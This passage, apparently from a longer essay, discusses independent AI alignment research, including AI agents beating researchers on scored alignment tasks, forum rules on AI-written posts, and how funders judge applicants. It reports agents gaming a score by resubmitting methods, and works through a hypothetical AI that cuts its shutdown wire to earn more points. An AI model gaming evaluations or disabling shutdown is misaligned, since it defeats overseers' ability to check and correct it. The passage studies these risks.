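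In the much larger survey by Evans, covering biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, automated judges also agreed only weakly with scientists. Telling a model to act as a scientist, or letting it look up papers, helped very little. But a small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers, so models may be able to learn this kind of judgement. The scientists were themselves biased towards ideas that resembled their own.

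### Why AI agents did better when they had a score

In August 2026, the month that *TASTE* appeared, Chen and colleagues reported that AI agents had outperformed experienced researchers at part of alignment research. The agents tried to reduce ten failures in small models, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and used it on the model. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again.

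The 30 human ideas came from 28 researchers, each of whom had at least a year's experience in technical safety and had written a paper on one of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six and a half hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

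Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents in several ways. The humans couldn't improve an idea after seeing how it performed. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. Even so, the methods worked on a test the agents never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

These results fit with the poor scores on *TASTE*, because an agent that can reliably score its ideas doesn't need good judgement about any single one. Suppose one method in 50 works well. An agent that tries 150 methods and measures each of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works well. If the agent has nothing to measure, and approves 60% of the good methods and 40% of the bad ones, its approval raises the chance that a method works from 2% to only about 3%.

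frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls the first kind of work "number-go-up" tasks, and notes that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising and why. A score can also mislead. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier result. To make cheating harder, they kept one test hidden, had another model read the code, and made each agent write up its method before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent an explanation afterwards. A lone researcher who works with a chatbot could use the same precautions.

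A theorist can use the agents' strength by finding a part of the theory that can be measured as a number. In the invented example, the researcher could define R so that anybody can calculate it from a model's answers, then have agents measure whether it grows during training, which they could do well. But the researcher still has to decide whether R has anything to do with safety, the kind of question chatbots are worst at answering.

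### What a proof checker settles

If a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file, even if a sycophantic chatbot wrote every line. The reader only needs to check that none of the assumptions is really an unproved step. Lean could confirm, for example, that R approaches 1 in the equation for resonance, but not that any AI system obeys the equation.

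The gap is harder to see when the definitions sound reasonable. Suppose a researcher wants to prove that an AI system will let people switch it off, and calls a system *obedient* if it stops whenever it receives a shutdown signal. The researcher's system always does what earns it the most points, and once the signal arrives, it earns 1 point for stopping and 0 for carrying on. Lean will accept a short proof that this system is obedient.

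Now suppose the system can cut the wire that carries the signal. It earns 10 points if it works without interruption, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will try to switch it off. If it leaves the wire alone, it can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 points. If it cuts the wire, it gets 10, so it cuts the wire. The theorem is still true, since the system would stop if the signal reached it, but the researcher's definition didn't cover what the system might do beforehand. A real language model also may not choose its actions by adding up points, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to it.

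A theorem can also be empty because its assumptions contradict each other. No system satisfies such assumptions, and Lean will accept any conclusion from them. A chatbot having trouble completing a proof might add an assumption that contradicts the others, and the researcher might not notice. One safeguard is to have Lean check a concrete example that meets every assumption. Another is to ask somebody who didn't help write the definitions to explain in ordinary words what the theorem claims, and whether it would still hold if the system could do something the definitions leave out.

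### Forum rules on AI-written posts

Independent researchers who want human readers usually publish on forums, which have received large numbers of AI-written posts. In 2025 LessWrong's moderators rejected work that a language model had generated or heavily co-written. They also had a standard rejection reason for posts whose author seemed to be in an "LLM sycophancy trap". In 2026 the site began allowing AI-written text if the author puts it in labelled sections.

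The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, at first required authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. According to the second version of its policy (EA Forum, 2026), some people who had barely used AI added unnecessary notices, while others began low-effort AI-written posts by claiming to have edited them substantially. Since 3 July 2026, software has estimated how much of each new post a model wrote, and the site labels posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Authors can see the label in advance by saving a draft, and can dispute it.

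The moderators' main concern was wasted time. They had seen many posts that looked like good work but contained at most a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar mismatch in research proposals. It compared proposals from six language models with papers that researchers in the same fields went on to publish. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which were which, rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on chances of success. Readers can therefore no longer take clear, professional writing as a sign that somebody has thought hard about the content.

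One critic of LessWrong's plan to label AI text complained that labels would shut out good work. Somebody might spend weeks guiding a model through useful alignment research, only for readers to treat the result like careless AI text. They would then have to persuade people to read it, which is hardest for somebody the community doesn't already know. A moderator replied that the site allows people to use AI for the research itself, and that anyone who looked through the rejected posts would see why unlabelled AI text would make the site worse. The critic suggested judging posts by their content, but moderators would then have to read many bad posts closely.

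A commenter on the EA Forum policy raised a more basic objection, that the rule concerns only who wrote the words. An author who accepts a chatbot's faulty reasoning and retells it in their own words gets no label. If another author checks every step but lets a model write the final text, readers may skip the post because of its label. The second author can give readers a good reason to ignore the label by including a machine-checked proof or the results of a preregistered experiment. A theorist whose argument is still informal has no such evidence and will find it harder to get a human critic to read an AI-written post.

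## Warning signs that peers and funders look for

Funders can't study every applicant's theory, so they look for quicker signs that the applicant will do good work alone. Some signs concern the work, such as whether the researcher can say what would prove it wrong, and others concern the researcher's circumstances, such as whether anyone senior talks to them regularly. These signs are somewhat informative, but a funder who treats them as a pass-or-fail test will reject some of the people most worth funding.

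### The Long-Term Future Fund's high bar

The Long-Term Future Fund supported many independent alignment researchers before it closed. Its managers, who wrote frankly about their decisions, disagreed about how risky independent work is. In a December 2020 question session, fund manager Adam Gleave said it was hard for people to do great work independently. He wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Other managers worried more about perverse incentives inside organisations, especially universities, and were more willing to fund people working independently.

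Gleave repeated the point in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, saying he had "a fairly high bar" for long-term independent research. He was explaining a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi, who later founded Refine, for a year of work on alignment. Three features of the application reassured Gleave. Shimi had research experience from a doctorate, which made him more likely to make progress with little oversight. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI, was informally mentoring him for about an hour a week, which gave him some accountability and an independent perspective. Shimi also hoped to join an organisation eventually, but the pandemic had made it hard to find a position. Hubinger was also a guest manager at the fund but took no part in the vote.

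An hour a week gives somebody else about 50 chances a year to notice a mistake before more work depends on it. Gleave's main concern was Shimi's record. Shimi's earlier papers, on distributed computing, had six citations in total, and Gleave didn't know that field well enough to judge them, so the decision depended mostly on Shimi's recent writing about AI.

When a reader later described the fund as sceptical of independent researchers, another manager objected. That manager thought independent research was a big trap for certain people, who could waste their talent and have some bad experiences, but also expected many great things to come out of it. The manager knew of almost no other funder that had supported so many independent researchers, and was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school than independent research.

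A commenter in the 2020 session argued that independent work had already been shown to succeed, because the people who started the existing AI safety organisations had no mentors in AI safety. Their successors have more support than they did. The founders' success is good evidence that people can succeed without a mentor, but it doesn't show a funder how often they do. The founders are well known because their organisations survived, and nobody has a list of the people who worked alone at the same time and made no progress.

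### Three routes to a grant

Wentworth gives an applicant's view in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, summarising what one of the fund's managers told him. To get a grant, an alignment researcher usually needed an application that clearly showed an understanding of the alignment problem and a real strategy, a reference from somebody the managers knew and trusted, or public writing that showed the same understanding and strategy. Such applications were rare, and Wentworth expected most newcomers to get in through public writing.

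All three routes depend on legibility, which is how easily an outsider can judge the quality of work or plans. Wentworth therefore advises applicants to explain the intuitions behind their strategy and to put examples before general explanations. Theorists should also sketch possible experiments.

Wentworth's main test comes from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask chemists at Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were, and later why they weren't working on them. An alignment researcher should be able to say what the main obstacles to alignment are and how the proposed work would address one of them. Wentworth thinks the most common mistake among newcomers is having no answer. He guesses that a large majority of people who answer clearly get funded, though he doesn't consider a clear answer essential.

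Hamming's question works well for identifying projects with no connection to alignment, but less well when the connection is only in the researcher's wording. The hypothetical researcher who wanted to give models "integrity" could easily answer that corruption is the main obstacle and integrity is the cure. A funder would learn more by asking for an example of a model that has integrity and one that lacks it.

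Some alignment researchers object to any request for a detailed plan, because nobody can write a technical specification of an approach they haven't found yet. That objection is reasonable for exploratory work, but a researcher who is still exploring can usually say which existing approaches seem inadequate and why, and name someone who will read the results.

### Paying for work that a funder can't judge

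In its April 2019 round, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended three grants of $30,000 for independent "deconfusion" research, which clarifies basic concepts. The same manager proposed all three and gave nearly the same reasons each time: the research directions were promising, the manager learned a lot about AI safety from every conversation with the grantee, and researchers at MIRI would assess the results.

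Arranging an assessment in advance is an outside check, and it is better than hoping someone will comment on a forum post. But all three assessments were to come from one institute. A good conversation is also weaker evidence than it seems, since a person can be stimulating to talk to and still be wrong. The manager had founded a company with one of the three grantees, and mentioned this in the report.

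Oliver Habryka, who runs the company behind LessWrong, recommended another $30,000 in the same round for Alex Turner, then a doctoral student. Habryka liked that Turner had reviewed mathematics textbooks in public, asked early on for advice about what to study, and written up ideas clearly enough for people to criticise them. Habryka was much less keen on the research itself, which measured how much an AI system changes its surroundings, and thought it unlikely to help with the core of the alignment problem. Other researchers Habryka trusted were excited about it, and without their support Habryka would probably not have recommended the grant.

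By 2023 the fund had supported Turner several more times and approved a further $220,000. Habryka still had little enthusiasm for most of Turner's research directions, but he considered these grants among the fund's best in recent years. Turner had found more in an approach than Habryka expected, and Habryka thought it especially important to reward work that showed a funder to be partly wrong. In this case Turner's habits were a better guide to how the work would turn out than the funder's opinion of the topic, though Habryka was judging the result of his own bet.

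Habryka had even less evidence for judging Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose theory of learning agents is very technical. The fund agreed to pay half of Kosoy's stipend for two years, with MIRI paying the rest. Habryka had read relatively little of the central work and hadn't found anyone who could explain it fairly simply. The decision relied on good references and on Kosoy's contributions to other people's discussions, which suggested a deep understanding of alignment. Such contributions are useful evidence about any researcher whose main theory is hard to read, because finding the flaw in someone else's argument and explaining it in ordinary terms takes a skill that researchers also need for their own arguments.

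### What funders asked for in 2025 and 2026

Large funders have since become more specific about the work they want. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 mostly experimental areas. Applicants began with a 300-word statement. Open Philanthropy warned that it had a high bar for conceptual work on AI risk and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and advised applicants to avoid both if they had a choice. Anyone who proposed a new approach had to explain how it would deal with scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own.

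Most independent theorists work on those two topics. Open Philanthropy explained that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew, and didn't say that the topics mattered less. It described new approaches to superintelligence as important because the current ones may all fall short. So a rejection under that call might just mean that nobody on the staff could judge the proposal.

Other funders remain open to individuals. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* invited individual researchers and teams to apply for up to $1 million, or more in a second tier, over one to three years. EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, launched in 2026 to replace the Long-Term Future Fund, accepts applications from individuals at any time and typically gives less than $150,000. It expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to achieve a great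 deal. But its managers think the field mainly lacks organisations, so a theorist who wants to keep working alone isn't their preferred applicant.

*Some ways I think about evaluating grant applications* gives the view of someone who has assessed proposals for two other grant programmes. This evaluator favours applicants who can list concrete results, and likes to give the first grant to outsiders without connections. But the evaluator runs applications through software that detects AI-written text, rejects incomplete ones, and uses the rough rule that nearly everyone qualified for a research grant either has a doctorate and a research post or is studying for a doctorate. That rule saves a lot of time, but applied strictly it would have excluded Wentworth, who never went to graduate school.

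### Applicants whom others have rejected

A funder who finds a promising project without money should ask why nobody else has paid for it. The risk is what economists call adverse selection, where the people who apply are worse on average than the whole group. Gleave noticed this among applicants seeking money for a doctorate. Strong students can usually get funding from a university or a government, so those who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund were disproportionately people whom other funders had turned down. One exception was an applicant who was ineligible for most of the usual sources. He received five offers, from universities including Oxford and Cambridge.

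*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. If several funders could have supported a project but it depends on one funder's money, that funder is the only one who wanted to support it, and the others may have known something that funder didn't.

Suppose one applicant in ten does valuable work, and an earlier funder approves 70% of those applicants and 20% of the rest. Only 4% of the applicants this funder rejects do valuable work, so a second funder who assumes the usual 10% will be too optimistic about them.

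In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, the fund manager Linch Zhang described real rejections, with some details changed to protect the applicants. In one, an academic claimed to be proposing a new line of research. None of the managers knew the area, so Zhang found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said it was a common line of inquiry there. Another application had endorsements and plenty of buzzwords, but even after careful reading the managers couldn't tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. A third applicant sounded clever but had produced nothing from an earlier grant, not even a negative result, and hadn't explained why.

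Zhang also described a mistake, calling it a good example of the harm too much caution can do. Zhang began investigating one applicant over minor doubts, but another funder paid for the project before the investigation was finished. None of the worries came true.

A founder of the forecasting site Manifold recalled in the discussion of Zhang's examples that the site looked "pretty sketchy" at first and that two programmes turned it down. The writer Scott Alexander's grants programme funded it anyway, and a former chair of the Long-Term Future Fund later listed Manifold among that fund's great grants.

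Funders can consult each other, but they should share facts more than verdicts. Passing on a scientist's remark that a research question is old can save the next funder a week. If a funder says only "We weren't convinced", others may adopt what was one person's hasty judgement. Zhang accepted that closely coordinated funders are more likely to make the same mistakes, and that independent funders are more likely to rescue an unusual project.

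Rejection by employers is a weaker warning sign. A commenter in the 2020 session pointed out that entry-level AI safety jobs were so competitive that failing to get one was not a strong sign of poor ability, and a fund manager agreed.

### Signs, errors and innocent explanations

Each error that working alone makes more likely leaves signs that outsiders can see. The same signs often have a harmless cause, so peers and funders need a question that helps them tell which it is.

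| What an outsider sees | Error it may indicate | Innocent explanation | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author never says what would prove the theory wrong | A theory that fits every result | The theory is new, or concerns systems that nobody has built | What proof, counterexample or experiment would make you give this up? |
| The work names no earlier research | Rediscovery | The author knows the research and cited it badly | Who came closest to this before, and where did they stop? |
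| The text has many coined terms and no examples | A private framework | The author is a poor writer, or the idea is at an early stage | What is one case that this term covers, and one similar case that it doesn't? |
| The author's views haven't changed in years | Drift | The changes are in unpublished notes, or the views were right | What did you believe two years ago that you now think is false, and how did you find out? |
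| Other researchers never respond | Nobody has checked the work | Nobody has read it | Whom did you ask to read it, and what was their best objection? |
| An earlier grant produced nothing | An idea that failed without the author admitting it | A negative result that the author didn't think worth publishing | What did you try, and why didn't it work? |

How a researcher answers questions about these signs matters more than the signs themselves. Researchers who have changed their minds can usually say when and why, with details that are hard to invent. Those who have asked for criticism can repeat the best objection, and don't just say that the critics missed the point.

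Questions about what would refute a theory work better in conversation than on a form. Applicants who know that a funder wants a list of possible refutations will supply one, and a chatbot can write a convincing list even for a theory that nothing could refute. In a conversation, the funder can pick one item and ask what the applicant would do if it happened.

None of these signs helps much to predict drift, because drift happens after the grant begins. Wentworth's natural abstraction project started with a definite claim and planned experiments, and only later became mostly theory. To catch drift, a funder would have to ask the questions again during the grant.

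### Whom a warning sign wrongly rejects

Nobody has measured how often any of these signs appears in good and bad research. In an invented example of a fairly informative sign, 100 of 1,000 applicants do valuable work, and the sign appears in 20% of them and 60% of the rest.

| | Valuable work | Other work | Chance that the work is valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 20 | 540 | 3.6% |
| Sign absent | 80 | 360 | 18% |
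| All applicants | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Applicants without the sign are five times as likely to do valuable work as those with it. But more than four in five applicants without it still won't, so its absence is a poor reason for confidence. A funder who rejects everyone with the sign also turns away 20 of the 100 people worth funding.

Those 20 are unlikely to be a random sample of good researchers. Signs such as unfamiliar terms, missing citations and silence from peers are more common among people who came from another field or know nobody in this one. If 80 of the 100 valuable researchers have connections in the field, the sign might appear in 8 of them and in 12 of the 20 outsiders. The totals are the same as before, but the rule now rejects 10% of the good insiders and 60% of the good outsiders, so a field that hopes for new ideas from outsiders would lose most of the good ones.

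Asking a follow-up question recovers many of the valuable researchers who show the sign. If 80% of them can answer it well, and 10% of the others with the sign can, then 70 applicants pass. Of those, 16 (23%) do valuable work, a higher share than among applicants who never showed the sign. The funder then has 510 applicants to consider instead of 440, and has kept 96 of the 100 valuable ones. Questioning all 560 people with the sign takes 140 hours at 15 minutes each.

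Counting warning signs can mislead a funder because one sign may cause another. Two independent signs as informative as this one would reduce the chance of valuable work to about 1.2%. But coined terms make an essay hard to read, and hard essays get fewer replies, so a researcher with many coined terms and no replies may have only one problem. A funder who treats these signs as independent will be too pessimistic.

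How much a funder should worry about rejecting a good project, compared with funding a bad one, depends on what success is worth. Suppose applicants who show a warning sign have between a 2.5% and 5% chance of success. If successful projects are worth 20 times their cost and the rest are worth nothing, a grant is a good bet only when the chance of success is above 5%, so the funder should decline these applicants. If successful projects are worth 40 times their cost, the threshold falls to 2.5% and the funder should accept them. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* recommends thinking about rejections this way, because a harmless failure loses only the grant, while rejecting a great project can lose far more. The argument is weaker if the project could do damage, or if easily available funding attracts people who are good at sounding promising.

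### How closely the judges look

Funders rarely had time for careful questions. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, reported that it received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023. Its managers usually worked on it for three to ten hours a week, alongside other jobs. By the end, one manager typically assessed each application and Bergal gave it a second look. The managers discussed grants with each other much less than before, which Bergal described as a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

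A colleague estimated that the fund's staff was equivalent to about one and a half full-time people. At 1,800 working hours a year per person, that comes to about three hours per application, including administration. By comparison, Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda for the 2016 review.

Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, told rejected applicants that funding decisions are very noisy and that the fund was likely to keep making mistakes. Zhang suggested that applicants who were still excited about a project continue it in their own time or look for money elsewhere. This advice is honest, but someone with a hopeless theory can follow it just as easily. The fund generally didn't give detailed reasons for rejections, so applicants often had no specific objection to answer.

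Silence from other researchers is even less informative. Experienced researchers ignore most posts, so an unknown author with a good idea will usually hear nothing. Suppose 10% of posts by unknown authors are valuable, and 80% of the valuable posts and 90% of the others get no serious reply. Silence then lowers the chance that a post is valuable only from 10% to 9%. Silence is more informative when the author has sent a short, clear question to ten suitable people and none has answered, though even then they may all have been busy.

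Reviewers also disagree about what good research looks like. One manager in the 2023 session said they disagreed substantially with colleagues about which kinds of alignment research were likely to be productive. Most applications had only one assessor, so the outcome could depend on who that was. Experienced safety researchers agreed little better than chance in the first round of scoring for *TASTE*, so the problem isn't limited to one fund.

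When EA Funds announced the fund's closure, it also said that grantmakers seldom understand an area deeply without many years of experience in it, so they find it hard to become confident in a promising idea that other people overlook or look down on. The fund had tried to avoid this by relying on managers who spent most of their time doing research or running organisations. These managers knew more than full-time grantmakers would have, but had less time to read.

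### Reviewers who share a community

More reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field whose researchers, funders and company employees often live in the same few cities and are friends, former colleagues or partners. Many of its organisations depend on the same small group of donors. According to the article, people in such a community may mistake groupthink for truth, and a few ideas can dominate everybody's priorities. Transformer has a disclosed interest here because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

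Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen members for a new team, said it was much easier to take people he already knew, because he had to vet strangers from the internet. People who want to join the Alignment Forum have to earn the trust of its existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Academics who study language complained that newcomers to interpretability didn't engage with mainstream conferences and tended to rediscover existing methods.

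The article also quotes researchers who think studies of scheming risk repeating the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes language 50 years ago. They argue that researchers who worry about AI may be too quick to see rogue behaviour in their results. They add that most claims come from a small, overlapping group of authors, in a close community that has argued superintelligence could arrive soon. These critics take the risk seriously and want stronger evidence for it. A funder from the same community might not notice the problem, because the conclusion would seem natural.

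The evaluator who likes to fund outsiders also gives extra credit to applicants they know and think well of, because years of acquaintance reveal more about someone's judgement than an application can. This helps explain why references matter so much. But a former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund chose not to return, partly because they doubted a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision.

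A second reference is more useful when the referee judged the applicant independently of the first. Suppose a referee endorses 70% of applicants who do valuable work and 20% of those who don't. One endorsement raises the chance that an applicant's work is valuable from 10% to 28%, and a second, independent one raises it to 58%. If the second referee always agrees with the first, the chance stays at 28%, even though the application appears to have twice the support.

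A funder can therefore give different questions to different reviewers. A mathematician with no interest in AI can say whether a theorem is correct and whether it is already known, as Zhang's scientist did for the supposedly new line of research. Someone who knows alignment can better judge whether the theorem would help. Outsiders make mistakes about its usefulness because they may not see why anyone would want the result. MIRI made this complaint about its reviewers in 2016.

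On Lightcone Commons, the platform that is distributing much of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money, several evaluators each rank the projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give them. An unusual proposal therefore needs to convince only some of the evaluators. But if the evaluators all learned the subject from the same people, combining their rankings will not remove the errors they share.

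### Judging thinkers by their best ideas

Scott Alexander's 2019 essay *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* makes the best-known case against rejecting people for their worst ideas. Isaac Newton spent years looking for hidden messages in the Bible, and Linus Pauling made wildly exaggerated claims for vitamin C. Anyone who dismissed them for this would have missed some of the most important discoveries in science. Alexander imagines a box that produces scientific theories, of which half are false and the rest are true and as important as relativity. The box would be one of the most valuable objects in the world, because people could test the theories and keep the true ones.

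On this view, a warning sign in one part of a researcher's work is no reason to ignore the rest. Someone with an unfalsifiable theory of superintelligence may also have a neat counterexample to another person's proposal, and the counterexample is just as good whoever found it. But Alexander adds that if somebody has had 99 bad ideas, their hundredth probably has a flaw too, even if it looks good at first.

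The box is valuable only because people can test its output. If nobody could tell the true theories from the false ones, every theory would have a 50% chance of being wrong, and an argument that relied on five of them would be right about 3% of the time. Much of alignment theory is closer to this untestable case. Alexander's advice therefore works best for ideas a reader can check, such as a proof, a counterexample or a prediction about a small model.

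Ignoring a researcher's bad ideas works better for readers than for funders. A reader can take one good idea from an essay and ignore the others. Somebody who pays for three years of unsupervised research is also relying on the researcher's judgement about which ideas to pursue, and bad ideas are evidence about that judgement. A funder can instead pay for a few months of work on the one idea that seems good, then look at the result. The Long-Term Future Fund did something similar when it accepted long shots for a first grant and set a higher bar for renewing it.
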